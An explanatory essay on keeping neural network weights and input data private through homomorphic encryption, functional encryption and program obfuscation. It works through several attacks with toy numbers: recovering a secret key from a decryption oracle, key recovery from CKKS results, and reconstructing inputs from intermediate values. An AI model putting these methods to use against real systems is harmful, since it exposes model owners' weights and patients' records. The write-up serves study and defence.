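SONNI has a larger practical drawback that the 0.2% does not include. The data owner learns the test positions during the check and could tell the server, so the model owner needs a new shuffle for every query. Because the model owner shuffles the weights before encrypting them, it would have to encrypt and upload the model again each time, losing the main convenience of multi-key encryption. This is tolerable at 18.5 MB but impractical at terabytes. SONNI also lengthens the chain of multiplications and does not support rotations, which move numbers between slots. Some common methods of matrix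 multiplication need rotations. When a check fails, the model owner cannot tell whether the server or the data owner cheated. Sperling and Kulkarni leave this open, because a dishonest data owner could otherwise get an honest server blacklisted.

SONNI relies on the hash to protect the data owner. A dishonest model owner could name an answer slot as the test slot and receive the hash of the masked answer. The proof treats this as safe unless someone breaks the hash. But the model owner knows the multiplier, so if only a few rounded answers are possible, it can mask and hash each one and see which matches.

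### Decrypting on request

A party who decrypts ciphertexts without knowing what they contain can be tricked into revealing the weights or, worse, its own secret key. In the unprotected protocol, the server could send the toy ciphertext (0, 0, 8). The model owner computes 8·11 = 88, adds smudging noise of 3 and returns 91. Dividing by 8 gives 11.4, which rounds to the model owner's secret key, 11. This works because the key is small. Real keys also have small coefficients, typically −1, 0 or 1, so one such answer can reveal the whole key. The smudging noise cannot prevent this, because it has to be small enough for honest results to decrypt correctly. The server can again disguise the ciphertext by adding encryptions of zero. With the key, the data owner can decrypt every weight the model owner has uploaded.

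Cryptographers call a party that decrypts whatever it receives a decryption oracle. In their strictest standard test, adaptive chosen-ciphertext security, the attacker has a target ciphertext and an oracle that will decrypt anything else. The attacker can choose each request based on earlier replies, and the encryption scheme passes only if the attacker still learns nothing about the target.

No homomorphic scheme can pass this test. Suppose the target is the encrypted weight (43, 7). The attacker adds 24 to the first part, which adds 1 to the message, and submits (67, 7). This is a different ciphertext, so the oracle decrypts it and returns 2. The attacker subtracts 1 to recover the weight. Ordinary encryption can prevent this by rejecting altered ciphertexts, but a homomorphic scheme must let a server alter them. Larger keys or a harder mathematical problem would not stop the attack, so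 protection has to come from controlling which ciphertexts the key holders agree to decrypt.

### Proofs of correct computation

The server could attach a cryptographic proof that its ciphertext is the output of the agreed network, run on the weights and the input that the owners uploaded. The model owner would decrypt only if the proof is valid. A Silver Platter ciphertext would fail this check because the agreed network never outputs its own weights. The ciphertext that extracts the key would also fail. Unlike hidden test values, a sound proof covers every slot, so stealing a single weight is as hard as stealing them all. Checking the proof requires no secret information, since the proof is about ciphertexts that the model owner is allowed to see anyway.

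The proof does not show that the uploads were honest. A party could upload a malformed ciphertext or public key, so the owners also need to prove that their uploads follow the encryption rules. The data owner can also still choose its inputs and learn about the model from the proper answers.

The server does most of the extra work, because it must both compute on the ciphertexts and prove that it did so correctly. Multiplying two encrypted numbers means multiplying polynomials with thousands of large coefficients, and the proof has to cover all of that work. Relinearization and bootstrapping also split numbers into digits or round them, and these operations are awkward for proof systems built around exact addition and multiplication.

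Spot checks take less computation but give weaker protection. Homomorphic computation normally gives the same output ciphertext for the same inputs, so the model owner can rerun a random sample of queries on the ciphertexts and compare the results without learning the answers. Checking one query in 512 would give a 1 in 512 chance of catching a false answer, the same chance SONNI with two test slots has of catching a single stolen weight. But a server that can get the secret key from one false answer would usually succeed before such a rare check caught it.

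### When an honest CKKS answer reveals the key

A decrypted CKKS result can leak the key even if the server computes everything correctly. *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (Li and Micciancio, 2021) traced the problem to the usual definition of security, which lets the attacker see ciphertexts but no decrypted results. This restriction seemed harmless for exact schemes, because an attacker who knows the inputs and the computation can work out the result anyway. But a CKKS result also contains noise, which the attacker could not have worked out.

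For the toy ciphertext (66, 20, 7), an exact scheme would output 2, whereas CKKS outputs 49/24, or about 2.04. Without smudging noise, the data owner could multiply this by 24 to recover 49, subtract the parts it knows to get the model owner's product, 77, and divide by 7 to get the model owner's key, 11. Li and Micciancio carried out the attack against the main CKKS libraries of the time and recovered secret keys.

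The remedy is to add noise to the result before anyone else sees it. Joint decryption already does this with smudging noise. A single key holder needs the same protection if it shares decrypted results, as when a hospital publishes scores it has decrypted. Rounding the result is less reliable, because an attacker who can push a value close to a rounding boundary can learn about the ciphertext's noise from whether the value rounds up or down.

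The smudging noise must be large enough for the noisiest ciphertext that a key holder might decrypt. If the owners choose the amount for the agreed network and a cheating server runs a different computation that produces more noise, that amount may be too small. Smudging noise and proofs of correct computation therefore depend on each other.

### The lattice problem underneath

Even with honest parties and carefully chosen noise, the encryption is only as strong as the ring learning with errors problem is hard. This is a variant of learning with errors, the problem of recovering a secret from many noisy equations. That problem can be restated as finding a nearby point in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions.

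The ring version of learning with errors saves space by reusing numbers. For four equations in four unknowns, the plain version needs 16 random numbers. The ring version needs only the four coefficients of one polynomial, which it shifts, changing some signs, to produce the other three equations. With 4,096 unknowns, it needs 4,096 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. This saving makes schemes like CKKS practical, but reusing the numbers also gives the lattice a structure that an attacker might exploit.

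On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. It applies to some versions of ring learning with errors and of its generalisation, module learning with errors, which combines several ring components. News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the results and that AI models wrote the machine-checked proofs.

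The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. It gives the running time as roughly n^(poly(k)·log n), where n is the degree of the ring, k is the number of components and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed k, the running time is quasi-polynomial in n, so it grows far more slowly than an exponential. If the exponent were exactly log₂ n, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 would raise the number of steps from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹. Under an exponential attack, doubling n doubles the exponent. These figures only illustrate the growth, because the real formula hides large constants.

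CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of two cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need much less computation. CIRG expects improvements soon but does not know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break practical systems. Anthropic told the panel that it had found no better attack on mainstream lattice schemes using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

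Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, was more pessimistic. Before the paper was out, he argued in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that the ring and module problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", and he expected the field to fall back on unstructured lattices despite their larger keys. After seeing the paper, he added in an update that the practical effect might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the attack's dependence on k (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*).

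CIRG's assessment does not estimate how much computation an attack on homomorphic encryption would take, and its estimates for the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards do not apply to it. Those standards keep the degree n at 256 and gain security by adding components. Ring-based homomorphic schemes have a single component and a degree in the thousands, and the new algorithm's advantage grows with the degree. That is a reason to study them separately, but it does not show that the attack is practical against them. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the modulus and the noise size also strongly affect whether an attack succeeds, and homomorphic schemes differ from the standards in these respects too.

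Attacks without a quantum computer are also improving. CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices, separate from Anthropic's work, that run in slightly less than exponential time. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) gives a key-recovery algorithm for problems of the ML-KEM type. The exponent in its running time is about n/(2 ln ln n), where n is now the total dimension. The gain over an exponential attack grows very slowly, since ln ln n reaches 3 only when n passes 500 million. The result assumes that the modulus grows no faster than a polynomial in n, so it does not automatically apply to every homomorphic scheme.

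If someone solved the ring problem at the sizes that CKKS uses, they could compute the model owner's secret key from the public key and read the uploaded weights without asking anyone for a partial decryption. A server could also keep copies of today's ciphertexts and decrypt them once such an attack exists, and new keys would not protect the old copies. This may be a smaller risk for weights, which a better model could make obsolete in a few years, than for medical records.

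Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) recommends choosing parameters today that can withstand attacks improved by AI. She co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, but her advice agrees with CIRG's recommendation to use the highest security level an application can support. For encrypted models, larger parameters mean slower computation and bigger ciphertexts. Moving to unstructured lattices would avoid Anthropic's attack but lose the ring's efficiency. Afshar and Goyal have built a multi-key scheme from plain learning with errors, so joint decryption does not depend on the ring.

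## Functional encryption: data that can be read only through a given model

Joint decryption requires the key holders to act every time someone reads an answer, and a cheating server can exploit a key holder who decrypts on request. In functional encryption, an authority instead decides in advance by issuing a key for one function, such as a particular model. The holder of that key can then apply the function to encrypted data without further approval.

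### Four algorithms and three parties

A functional encryption scheme consists of four algorithms:

- Setup produces a public key and a master secret key.
- KeyGen takes the master secret key and a function f and produces a functional key for f.
- Enc takes the public key and some data x and produces a ciphertext.
- Dec takes the functional key and the ciphertext and produces f(x) in plaintext.

*Illuminating the Dark or how to recover what should not be seen* (Carpov, Fontaine and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug company that wants to run a neural network on patients' health records. A health authority runs Setup and publishes the public key. The company shows the authority its network, and the authority decides whether to issue a functional key for it. The authority would refuse a key for a network that outputs its inputs. Patients encrypt their records with the public key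 and send them to the company, which can use the functional key to learn only the network's output for each record. The authority sees neither the records nor the outputs, and it needs no servers for the study after issuing the key.

With homomorphic encryption, usually only the client can decrypt the result, as in *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026). *Partially Encrypted Machine Learning using Functional Encryption* (Ryffel, Dufour-Sans and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a spam filter. A mail server cannot move a message to the spam folder if only the recipient can read the filter's result. With a functional key, the server can read that result, and nothing else, while the recipient is offline.

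A functional key also fixes what the server can compute. The Silver Platter attack worked because the model owner could not tell which computation had produced a ciphertext, whereas a functional key yields only the value of its own function. But the key works on every matching ciphertext its holder obtains, so nobody, including the authority, can block a single answer as a model owner can under joint decryption.

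### A key for a weighted sum

A neuron computes a weighted sum called the inner product of its inputs x and weights y, written x·y. In 2015, Abdalla, Bourse, De Caro and Pointcheval published a simple functional encryption scheme for inner products. *Functional Encryption in Secure Neural Network Training* (Ioniță and Ioniță, 2025) describes the scheme in full. The scheme works in a setting where it is easy to compute powers of a number g but hard to recover a large exponent from the result.

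Setup picks a secret number sᵢ for each entry of the data and publishes hᵢ = g^(sᵢ). To encrypt x, the data owner picks a random r and outputs g^r together with

hᵢ^r · g^(xᵢ) for each entry i.

The functional key for the weights y is the single number s·y. The key's holder raises each hᵢ^r · g^(xᵢ) to the power yᵢ, multiplies the results together and divides by g^r raised to the power s·y. The factors that contain r cancel, which leaves g^(x·y). If x·y is reasonably small, the holder can find it by trying exponents or looking up g^(x·y) in a table.

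For a toy example, take g = 2 and calculate modulo 47. The powers of 2 then repeat after 23 steps, so exponents count modulo 23. Let the data be x = (3, 2), the weights y = (4, 1) and the secrets s = (5, 7). The public values are h₁ = 2⁵ = 32 and h₂ = 2⁷, which leaves 34. With r = 6, the ciphertext is (17, 37, 12), where 17 is g^r. The functional key is 5·4 + 7·1 = 27, which leaves 4 modulo 23. The key holder computes

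37⁴ · 12¹ ≡ 9 and 17⁴ ≡ 2.

Dividing 9 by 2 modulo 47 gives 28, because 2·28 = 56, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 47. Since 28 is 2¹⁴ modulo 47, the answer is 14, which equals 3·4 + 2·1. The holder cannot tell from this answer whether the data was (3, 2), (2, 6) or (1, 10).

A second key changes this. The key for the weights (1, 2) is 5 + 14 = 19, and applying it to the same ciphertext gives 7. The holder of both keys can now solve

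4x₁ + x₂ = 14 and x₁ + 2x₂ = 7,

whose only solution is x = (3, 2). In general, d keys with linearly independent weights reveal all d entries of every ciphertext. The keys also give away the master secret, because 4s₁ + s₂ ≡ 4 and s₁ + 2s₂ ≡ 19 modulo 23 lead to s = (5, 7). None of this breaks the scheme, which promises only that key holders learn no more than the values their keys compute. The authority therefore has to limit the number of keys it issues, counting together the keys of any holders who might pool them.

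### Hiding the model as well as the data

In the toy example, the key holder needed the weights 4 and 1 as exponents to decrypt. Ordinary functional encryption hides the data but is not designed to hide the function. This suits the drug company, which decrypts with its own model, but not a model owner who wants a rented server or a customer to decrypt.

Function-hiding schemes also protect the function f. *Simulation Secure Multi-Input Quadratic Functional Encryption* (Alborch Escobar, Canard and Laguillaumie) describes the goal as letting the key holder learn f(x) but nothing else about x or f. This is impossible if anyone can encrypt. The holder of the key for the weights (4, 1) could encrypt (1, 0) and decrypt it to 4, then encrypt (0, 1) and decrypt it to 1. A function-hiding scheme must therefore keep its encryption key secret, and the people who encrypt must not collude with the holder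 of the functional key. For a model owner who rents a server, the danger is again that the server and the data owner collude, since together they could recover a neuron's weights one at a time.

Alborch Escobar and colleagues nest one ordinary inner-product scheme inside another, so that both the data and the weights are encrypted. Decryption uses a pairing, an operation that turns g₁^a and g₂^b into g₃^(ab) and so multiplies two hidden exponents. Pairings are slow, and one of the most efficient function-hiding schemes, by Kim and others, needs n + 1 of them for vectors of length n, according to *Privacy-Preserving Edge Computing from Pairing-Based Inner Product Functional Encryption* (2025). A single neuron that reads a 28-by-28-pixel image would need 785 pairings. In FENet, a system for training on encrypted digits, switching to a function-hiding scheme raised the training time from 2 hours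 to 26.

### Why later layers run in the clear

Pairings also explain why practical schemes stop at quadratic functions, which multiply at most two inputs together. A pairing puts the product of the two hidden exponents in a third group that has no pairing of its own, so the scheme cannot multiply it again. Quadratic functions are possible without pairings if the data owner encrypts every product xᵢxⱼ as an input to a weighted sum, but a 784-pixel image has 614,656 such products. Degree three is much harder. Alborch Escobar and colleagues note that a compact scheme for it would, together with a certain kind of pseudorandom generator, be enough to build program obfuscation. As of 2025, efficient schemes still covered only linear and quadratic functions, according to *Enhancing Noisy Functional Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Scheu-Hachtel and Zalonis, 2025).

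A homomorphic scheme can evaluate high-degree polynomials by computing on its own encrypted results. Functional encryption normally cannot do this, because its results are plaintext. Designers therefore run the first layer or two on encrypted data and the rest of the network unencrypted. The server can then read the intermediate values and must have the later layers' weights in plaintext, so hiding the first layer's function would protect only part of the model.

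Ryffel and colleagues built a quadratic scheme of this kind for recognizing images of digits. The encrypted part reduces an image's 784 pixels to 40 weighted sums, squares them and combines the squares into at most ten outputs. An ordinary network then predicts the digit from these outputs. Encrypting an image took 12.1 seconds, and evaluating the encrypted part took about 3 seconds.

### Working backwards from the intermediate values

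Carpov and colleagues measured how much a server can learn from these intermediate values. They trained neural networks to reconstruct the input from between one and ten of the values and, for comparison, trained others to do so from only the final classification, which the server is supposed to learn. They did not need to run any encryption, since functional encryption reveals the intermediate values to the server by design.

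On the MNIST digits, an attacker who knew only the classification could at best reconstruct the average image of that digit. With ten intermediate values, the reconstructions showed the writer's style. With one value, the attacker learned almost nothing beyond the classification, but the classifier was also much less accurate. Five quadratic outputs followed by a small plaintext network were a reasonable compromise, classifying about as accurately as ten outputs without the network and leaking less.

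The second test used census records of about 50,000 people. The classifier predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the attacker tried to infer the person's sex and race. The attacker guessed better with the intermediate values than with the income prediction alone. With six to ten of these values, the attacker could tell with very high confidence that a person was male. The results for race are less certain, because some categories made up only 1 to 3 percent of the records.

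These attacks need a set of typical inputs to train on, which is easy to get for digits and probably for many medical images. The attacker must also know the encrypted function, as the server does under an ordinary scheme.

Ryffel and colleagues tried to remove the leak through training. They made 60,000 images of digits in two fonts, treating the digit as public and the font as private. An attacking network given the ten outputs identified the font 93.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 96.9% when every image showed the same digit. Reducing the outputs from ten to four lowered the attacking network's average accuracy to 76.4% and barely affected digit recognition.

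They then trained the encrypted layers against a simulated attacker. At each step, training adjusts these layers to reduce

L(digit) − α · L(font),

where L(digit) is the classifier's error, L(font) is the error of an attacker that is also learning, and α sets how much weight the attacker's failure gets. The layers thus learn to produce outputs that help the classifier but not the attacker. Afterwards, ten other kinds of attacking model identified the font only 52.5% to 58.9% of the time, while the system still recognized more than 97.7% of the digits.

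This defence works only for a feature the designer chose in advance, and Ryffel and colleagues leave protecting all other features as an open problem. Carpov and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants the whole image could still apply their reconstruction method to this system. The font results also come from particular attackers, and a stronger one might exceed 58.9%.

### Leaks during training

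The problem is worse when a server trains a network on encrypted data, as in FENet and the earlier system CryptoNN. The server decrypts the first layer's weighted sums and also knows the weights, which it needs to update them. Ioniță and Ioniță point out that it can then recover the data by solving linear equations, as in the toy example. If the first layer has at least as many neurons as the input has entries, and the equations are independent, the sums decrypted from one encrypted image are enough to recover that image.

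Networks for images often meet this condition easily. The first layer of LeNet-5, an early image classifier, produces six grids of 28 by 28 sums, or 4,704 sums, far more than the number of pixels in its input. Ioniță and Ioniță fully recovered the network's encrypted inputs. For the larger ResNet-56, they needed only three of the first layer's sixteen channels to recover a colour photograph.

When there are fewer neurons than pixels, many images fit the equations. The attack then uses linear programming, a method for finding numbers that satisfy a set of equations and inequalities. The inequalities can encode an attacker's assumptions about photographs, for example that a pixel is close to the average of its four neighbours. On greyscale photographs of 1,024 pixels, adding such inequalities cut the mean squared error from 0.0347 to 0.0157 with 350 neurons, and from 0.0265 to 0.0063 with 500.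 Each image took between 80 and 400 milliseconds on an average computer. The neighbour rule would not help with text or categorical data, but if there are enough equations, solving them works for any kind of input.

Even a small first layer can reveal the images completely over the course of training. CryptoNN encrypts its data only once, but training changes the weights at every step, so the server needs new keys each time. Each new set of keys can add equations about the same images. With 784 pixels and 300 neurons, three sets would give 900 equations per image, which would determine every pixel if 784 of them are independent. Ioniță and Ioniță describe this attack but did not carry it out, since re-encrypting and shuffling the data would make it harder.

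Their main remedy is to keep the first layer's weights away from the server. The data owner computes the first layer without encryption and sends the server only the sums. On MNIST, a network trained this way reached 96.7% accuracy in 5 minutes, compared with 95.5% in 52 hours for CryptoNN, though the two timings come from different set-ups. The security argument, that the server has too few equations to find both the data and the weights, is plausible but not a proof. The remedy also gives the first layer to the data owner, so it does not suit a model owner who wants to keep the whole model secret.

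The functional key can also add random noise, so that its holder gets f(x) plus noise. Scheu-Hachtel and Zalonis use this to provide differential privacy, a guarantee that no single person's record changes the result by much. They used the method to train a logistic regression, a simple one-layer classifier, on encrypted records. It suits statistics about many people better than a diagnosis. A diagnosis has to depend on one person's record, so noise strong enough to hide that record would also make the diagnosis unreliable.

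### Keeping every layer encrypted

*Fully Encrypted Machine Learning Protocol using Functional Encryption* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2024) avoids revealing intermediate values. Its functional key for a layer f computes an encryption of f(x) instead of f(x) itself. The next layer's key accepts this ciphertext, and only the last key produces plaintext.

A simplified version with single numbers modulo 97 shows the idea. Suppose that the input is 3, the first layer multiplies by 4 and the second by 2. The key issuer picks the secrets 5 and 11, one for each layer:

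| Step | Calculation | Evaluator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the input | 3 / 5 | 20 |
| Key for the first layer | 4 · 5 / 11 | 90 |
| Apply the first key | 20 · 90 | 54 |
| Key for the second layer | 2 · 11 | 22 |
| Apply the second key | 54 · 22 | 24 |

The final result, 24, is correct because 3·4·2 = 24. The intermediate value, 12, appears only as 54, which is 12/11 modulo 97. This version is insecure because an evaluator who knows that the second layer multiplies by 2 could divide 22 by 2 to find the secret 11. The real scheme uses matrices instead of numbers, puts the keys in exponents and scrambles the values between layers with random linear functions.

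The method's encryption step must be linear so that applying it after a quadratic layer gives another quadratic function, for which a functional key is feasible. Since any polynomial can be split into quadratic steps, the method works in principle for deep networks with polynomial activations. Hong and colleagues prove that an evaluator learns nothing about a client's input beyond the final results, even if it deviates from the protocol and colludes with other clients. The evaluator never asks anyone to decrypt a ciphertext, so it has no decryption oracle to abuse. The proof assumes that the key distributor, who holds the master secret keys, is honest.

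They tested two-layer networks that square the output of every neuron. One sorts iris flowers into three species and the other classifies breast tumours:

| | Iris | Breast Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, hidden neurons, outputs | 4, 4, 3 | 9, 4, 2 |
| Weights, without added constants | 28 | 44 |
| Key generation | 1.05 hours | 3.61 hours |
| Encryption by the client | 0.93 seconds | 1.13 seconds |
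| Evaluation of one input | 1.11 hours | 3.32 hours |

The results matched those from unencrypted computation to within 10⁻⁷, but the networks are tiny. The digit classifier that Chen and colleagues ran with joint decryption in 2019 had about 54,800 weights and took 1.8 seconds. The newer protocol spends most of its time raising numbers to very large powers, and each of these operations takes about a third of a second.

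The time needed to generate keys grows roughly with a layer's number of outputs times the square of its number of inputs. By this rule, generating keys for the 784 pixels of a digit image instead of the nine tumour measurements would take about 7,600 times as long, or around three years. The measured times for the two small networks grew more slowly than this, so the true figure might be months. The distributor also has to make separate keys for each client, which removes much of the advantage of an authority that can issue one key and go offline. No one seems to have published a run of a larger network with every layer encrypted this way.

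Keeping the intermediate values encrypted does not hide the model either. The evaluator starts with the weights in plaintext and sends them to the key distributor, and the security proof assumes that the attacker knows the model. The protocol therefore suits a company that runs its own model on other people's data. A model owner who wants someone else to run the model and read its answers without learning the weights needs a way to hide the program itself.

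## Program obfuscation: a model anyone can run and nobody can read

Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that anyone can run it but nobody can understand its inner workings. An obfuscated skin cancer model would be an ordinary file that a hospital could copy to its own computers and run offline. The hospital would get readable diagnoses, and the photographs would never leave the building. This is the strongest version of a model that people can use but not read, because it needs nobody's help after delivery. Joint decryption needs the model owner's help with every answer, while functional encryption needs an authority to issue keys and can hide the weights only if the encryption key stays secret.

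Vitalik (2026), a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, writes in the overview *Obfuscation* that obfuscation cannot stop people from copying the program. The program also cannot keep a reliable record of its own use, because the recipient can always go back to a fresh copy. The model owner therefore could not limit a customer to a thousand questions. Obfuscation would hide the weights, but everyone with the file would have a working copy of the model.

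Obfuscation is also extremely slow. *SLIP-SEC* (2025) calls it the theoretically obvious way to run a protected model on an untrusted machine, then cites an estimate for a program that only checks whether 32 bits are all 1. Obfuscating that program would take 23.5 minutes, the result would fill 11.6 GB, and each run would take 77 seconds.

### Virtual black boxes

A customer who can only send questions to a server sees the model's answers and nothing else. Ideally, the recipient of an obfuscated model would learn no more than this customer. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a paper first published in 2001, call this property a virtual black box. The obfuscated program O(C) must compute the same function as the original C and be at most polynomially larger. In addition, for every efficient attacker A there must be an efficient simulator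 S such that

|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C = 1]| is negligible.

The attacker A sees the obfuscated code, while S can only submit inputs to the program C and see its outputs. Each then outputs 1 or 0 as a guess about a yes-or-no property of the program, such as whether a certain weight is positive. If having the code makes any such guess easier, the obfuscation has failed.

Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for all programs. Their proof uses a program that gives away a secret when someone runs it on its own code. Pick two random strings, α and β. The first half of the program answers β when the input is α and answers all zeros otherwise. The second half takes another program as its input, runs it on α and answers 1 if the result is β. Now make a decoy with the same second half but a first half that always answers zeros. With α = 1011 and β = 0110, the two compare as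 follows:

| | Real program | Decoy |
|---|---|---|
| First half, given 1011 | 0110 | 0000 |
| First half, given anything else | 0000 | 0000 |
| Second half, given its own first half | 1 | 0 |

Anyone who has the code can feed the first half to the second and see which program it is. Scrambling the code doesn't prevent this, because the second half only runs the program it receives and checks the output. Someone without the code would have to guess α, or write a program that happens to turn α into β. With 128-bit strings, each attempt succeeds with probability about 2⁻¹²⁸.

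The argument needs an extra step for circuits, which accept only inputs of a fixed length, because the obfuscated first half may be too long for the second half to take as input. Barak and colleagues solve this with a simple kind of homomorphic encryption. The second half supplies an encrypted copy of α and computes single logic gates on encrypted bits. The attacker can then run the first half on the encrypted α one gate at a time and have the second half check the result.

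### What the theorem rules out

The theorem rules out a virtual black box method that works for every program. It holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time, makes occasional errors or has to hide only a single bit. For some programs, an attacker can reconstruct the complete original code from any equivalent version.

Restricting the method to neural networks would not help much. If factoring is hard, the counterexample can be written as a threshold circuit of constant depth. Each gate in such a circuit outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, so the circuit closely resembles a simple neural network with a fixed number of layers.

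However, the theorem does not show that any particular model is impossible to hide. Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as somewhat contrived, and a skin cancer classifier, unlike the counterexample, has no part that tests other programs. Some useful programs are easy to hide. For example, a program that checks a long random password can store a one-way hash of it, so reading the code does not reveal the password. But a trained network is far more complicated than a password check, and the theorem gives no method for hiding a network.

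### Models that people can learn from their answers

A stricter definition would require that a simulator, which can only query the program and see its answers, can produce something as good as anything an attacker can produce from the code. The attacker can output the code it received, which is a working copy of the program, so the simulator would have to build a working copy from the answers. Barak and colleagues point out that this is impossible for any program that is hard to learn from its answers.

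Any program that people can learn exactly from its answers is trivial to obfuscate. The neuron with the weights 4 and 1 from the functional encryption example is such a program, since two questions are enough to find both weights. The model owner can therefore publish the weights in plaintext and satisfy even the strictest definition of obfuscation, because anyone who can run the neuron can already work them out.

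The strictest definition therefore covers only models that a customer could copy anyway. Any deterministic function that satisfies some later definitions, designed for cryptographic uses, is also approximately learnable. A password check is easy to learn approximately, because a program that always answers "no" is right for every input but one. For a real network, experiments are needed to determine how many answers it takes to make a copy.

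### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also suggested a weaker goal that their proof does not rule out, now called indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. If two circuits have the same size and give the same answer to every input, and someone obfuscates one of them, no efficient test should reveal which one it was. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) shows that iO for circuits also works for neural networks, since one can convert a network into a circuit and back.

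A tiny network shows how little this guarantees. It multiplies its input by 2, replaces a negative result with zero and multiplies by 3, so it computes 3·max(0, 2x). A network with the weights 1 and 6 computes 6·max(0, x), which is the same function. Obfuscation hides which pair of weights the original network used, but anyone who runs it on x = 1 gets 6, which is the product of the weights. A competitor would not need to know which pair was the original, because either one gives a working model.

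With unlimited computing time, one method achieves perfect iO. It searches all circuits in a fixed order and outputs the smallest one that computes the same function as the original program, taking the first if several tie. Two equivalent programs always lead to the same output, so nobody can tell which was the original. But the output is an ordinary, unscrambled circuit that anyone can read, and if the model owner's network was already the smallest, the method could output it unchanged.

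iO does offer a relative guarantee. If some equivalent version of the model of similar size hides the weights, then obfuscating the original hides them too, because otherwise an attacker could tell the two obfuscated versions apart. The model owner does not have to find that version, but has no assurance that one exists.

According to *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Lu, Mazor and colleagues, 2026), Garg and others proposed the first general candidate for indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) in 2013, but its hardness assumption turned out to be false. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai built iO from well-studied assumptions. Vitalik puts the running time of such schemes above λ¹⁰, where λ is the security level. At λ = 100, that is more than 10²⁰ steps.

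### Obfuscating only the decryption step

A model owner does not have to obfuscate the whole network. Sora and Enrico, in *MachinaIO*, a proposal for a research team at the Ethereum Foundation, describe a shortcut that goes back to Garg and others. Homomorphic encryption protects the model, and obfuscation protects only a small program that decrypts the answers. Applied to a model, it would work as follows:

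1. The model owner encrypts the weights with a homomorphic scheme.
2. The model owner writes a small program that contains the secret key. The program accepts a ciphertext and a proof that the ciphertext is the output of the agreed network, and it decrypts only if the proof is valid.
3. The model owner obfuscates this program and sends it to the customer with the encrypted weights.
4. The customer runs the network on the encrypted weights, produces the proof and gives both the result and the proof to the program, which returns the answer in plaintext.

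The small program does offline what the model owner does in joint decryption. Without the proof, it would be very vulnerable to the Silver Platter attack, because the customer could use it to decrypt the weights. Its size depends on the decryption and proof checking, and barely on the size of the model. The customer still has to run the network homomorphically, which is slow, and also compute the proof.

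iO alone does not guarantee that the secret key stays hidden in the small program. Garg and others therefore encrypted the protected program twice, under two different keys. The customer computes on both copies and proves that the two results come from the same computation. A program that decrypts the first result and a program that decrypts the second then always give the same answers, so iO makes them indistinguishable. Since the second program does not contain the first key, the first copy stays protected. The security proof can replace that copy with an equivalent model, switch programs and then replace the other copy. Even so, the overall guarantee is still iO, which hides only which of several equivalent models the owner encrypted.

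*Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (Suegami and Bottazzi, 2025) extends the idea to one small obfuscated program that serves every application. Several parties can create it together, and it stays secure as long as one of them is honest. A blockchain keeps the records that a copyable program cannot, so the blockchain could limit how often a customer uses a model, though the customer would have to be online. The MachinaIO proposal also mentions restricting access to an advanced AI this way.

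### Diamond iO

The Ethereum Foundation's Machina iO team is trying to make obfuscation practical with a scheme called Diamond iO. Earlier schemes build iO from functional encryption, and running the obfuscated program requires performing one functional encryption inside another for every bit of the input. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) replaces this with a chain of matrix multiplications.

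The obfuscator publishes two matrices for each input bit, one for 0 and one for 1. To run the program on the input 011, the user multiplies the first bit's 0-matrix by the second bit's 1-matrix and then by the third bit's 1-matrix. With this method, 128 matrices can encode all 2⁶⁴ possible 64-bit inputs. The product encodes the input, and the user runs the program on it. The obfuscator also publishes a final piece of data that unmasks the answer only if the user ran the right program.

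The encodings must not all use the same secret, because subtracting one from another could reveal it. In a toy version without noise, the encoding of a bit x is s·(20 − x) modulo 97, where the secret s is 5. The encoding of 0 is then 3 and the encoding of 1 is 95. Their difference is −92, which equals 5 modulo 97, the secret. Diamond iO therefore multiplies the secret by a different factor for each bit value. With factors of 3 for a 0 and 8 for a 1, the secrets become 15 and 40 and the encodings become 9 and 81. Their difference is 25 modulo 97, which is none of the secrets. In the real scheme, noise also stops users from recovering a secret by dividing an encoding by the public number, here 20 or 19.

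The paper's June 2026 revision estimates that the new matrix step is at least 2¹¹⁸ times as fast as the one it replaces. The step now takes less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the total time needed to run the obfuscated program, and nearly all the rest goes into decrypting the underlying functional encryption. Even if the matrix step took only a nanosecond, the whole run would take more than 10²⁴ seconds, over two million times the age of the universe. In *Obfuscation (Part II)*, Vitalik (2026) calls the running time "planetary" where older schemes were "galactic", and suggests that a few more optimizations might make Diamond iO usable for some purposes, though by the paper's estimate those optimizations would have to be enormous.

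### From 4 bits to 64

The measured results are for much simpler programs. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, a summary of a podcast interview with the team, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than 6 hours and produces a 50 GB file. A 4-bit input has only 16 possible values, so a table of 16 answers would do the same job and hide the circuit perfectly.

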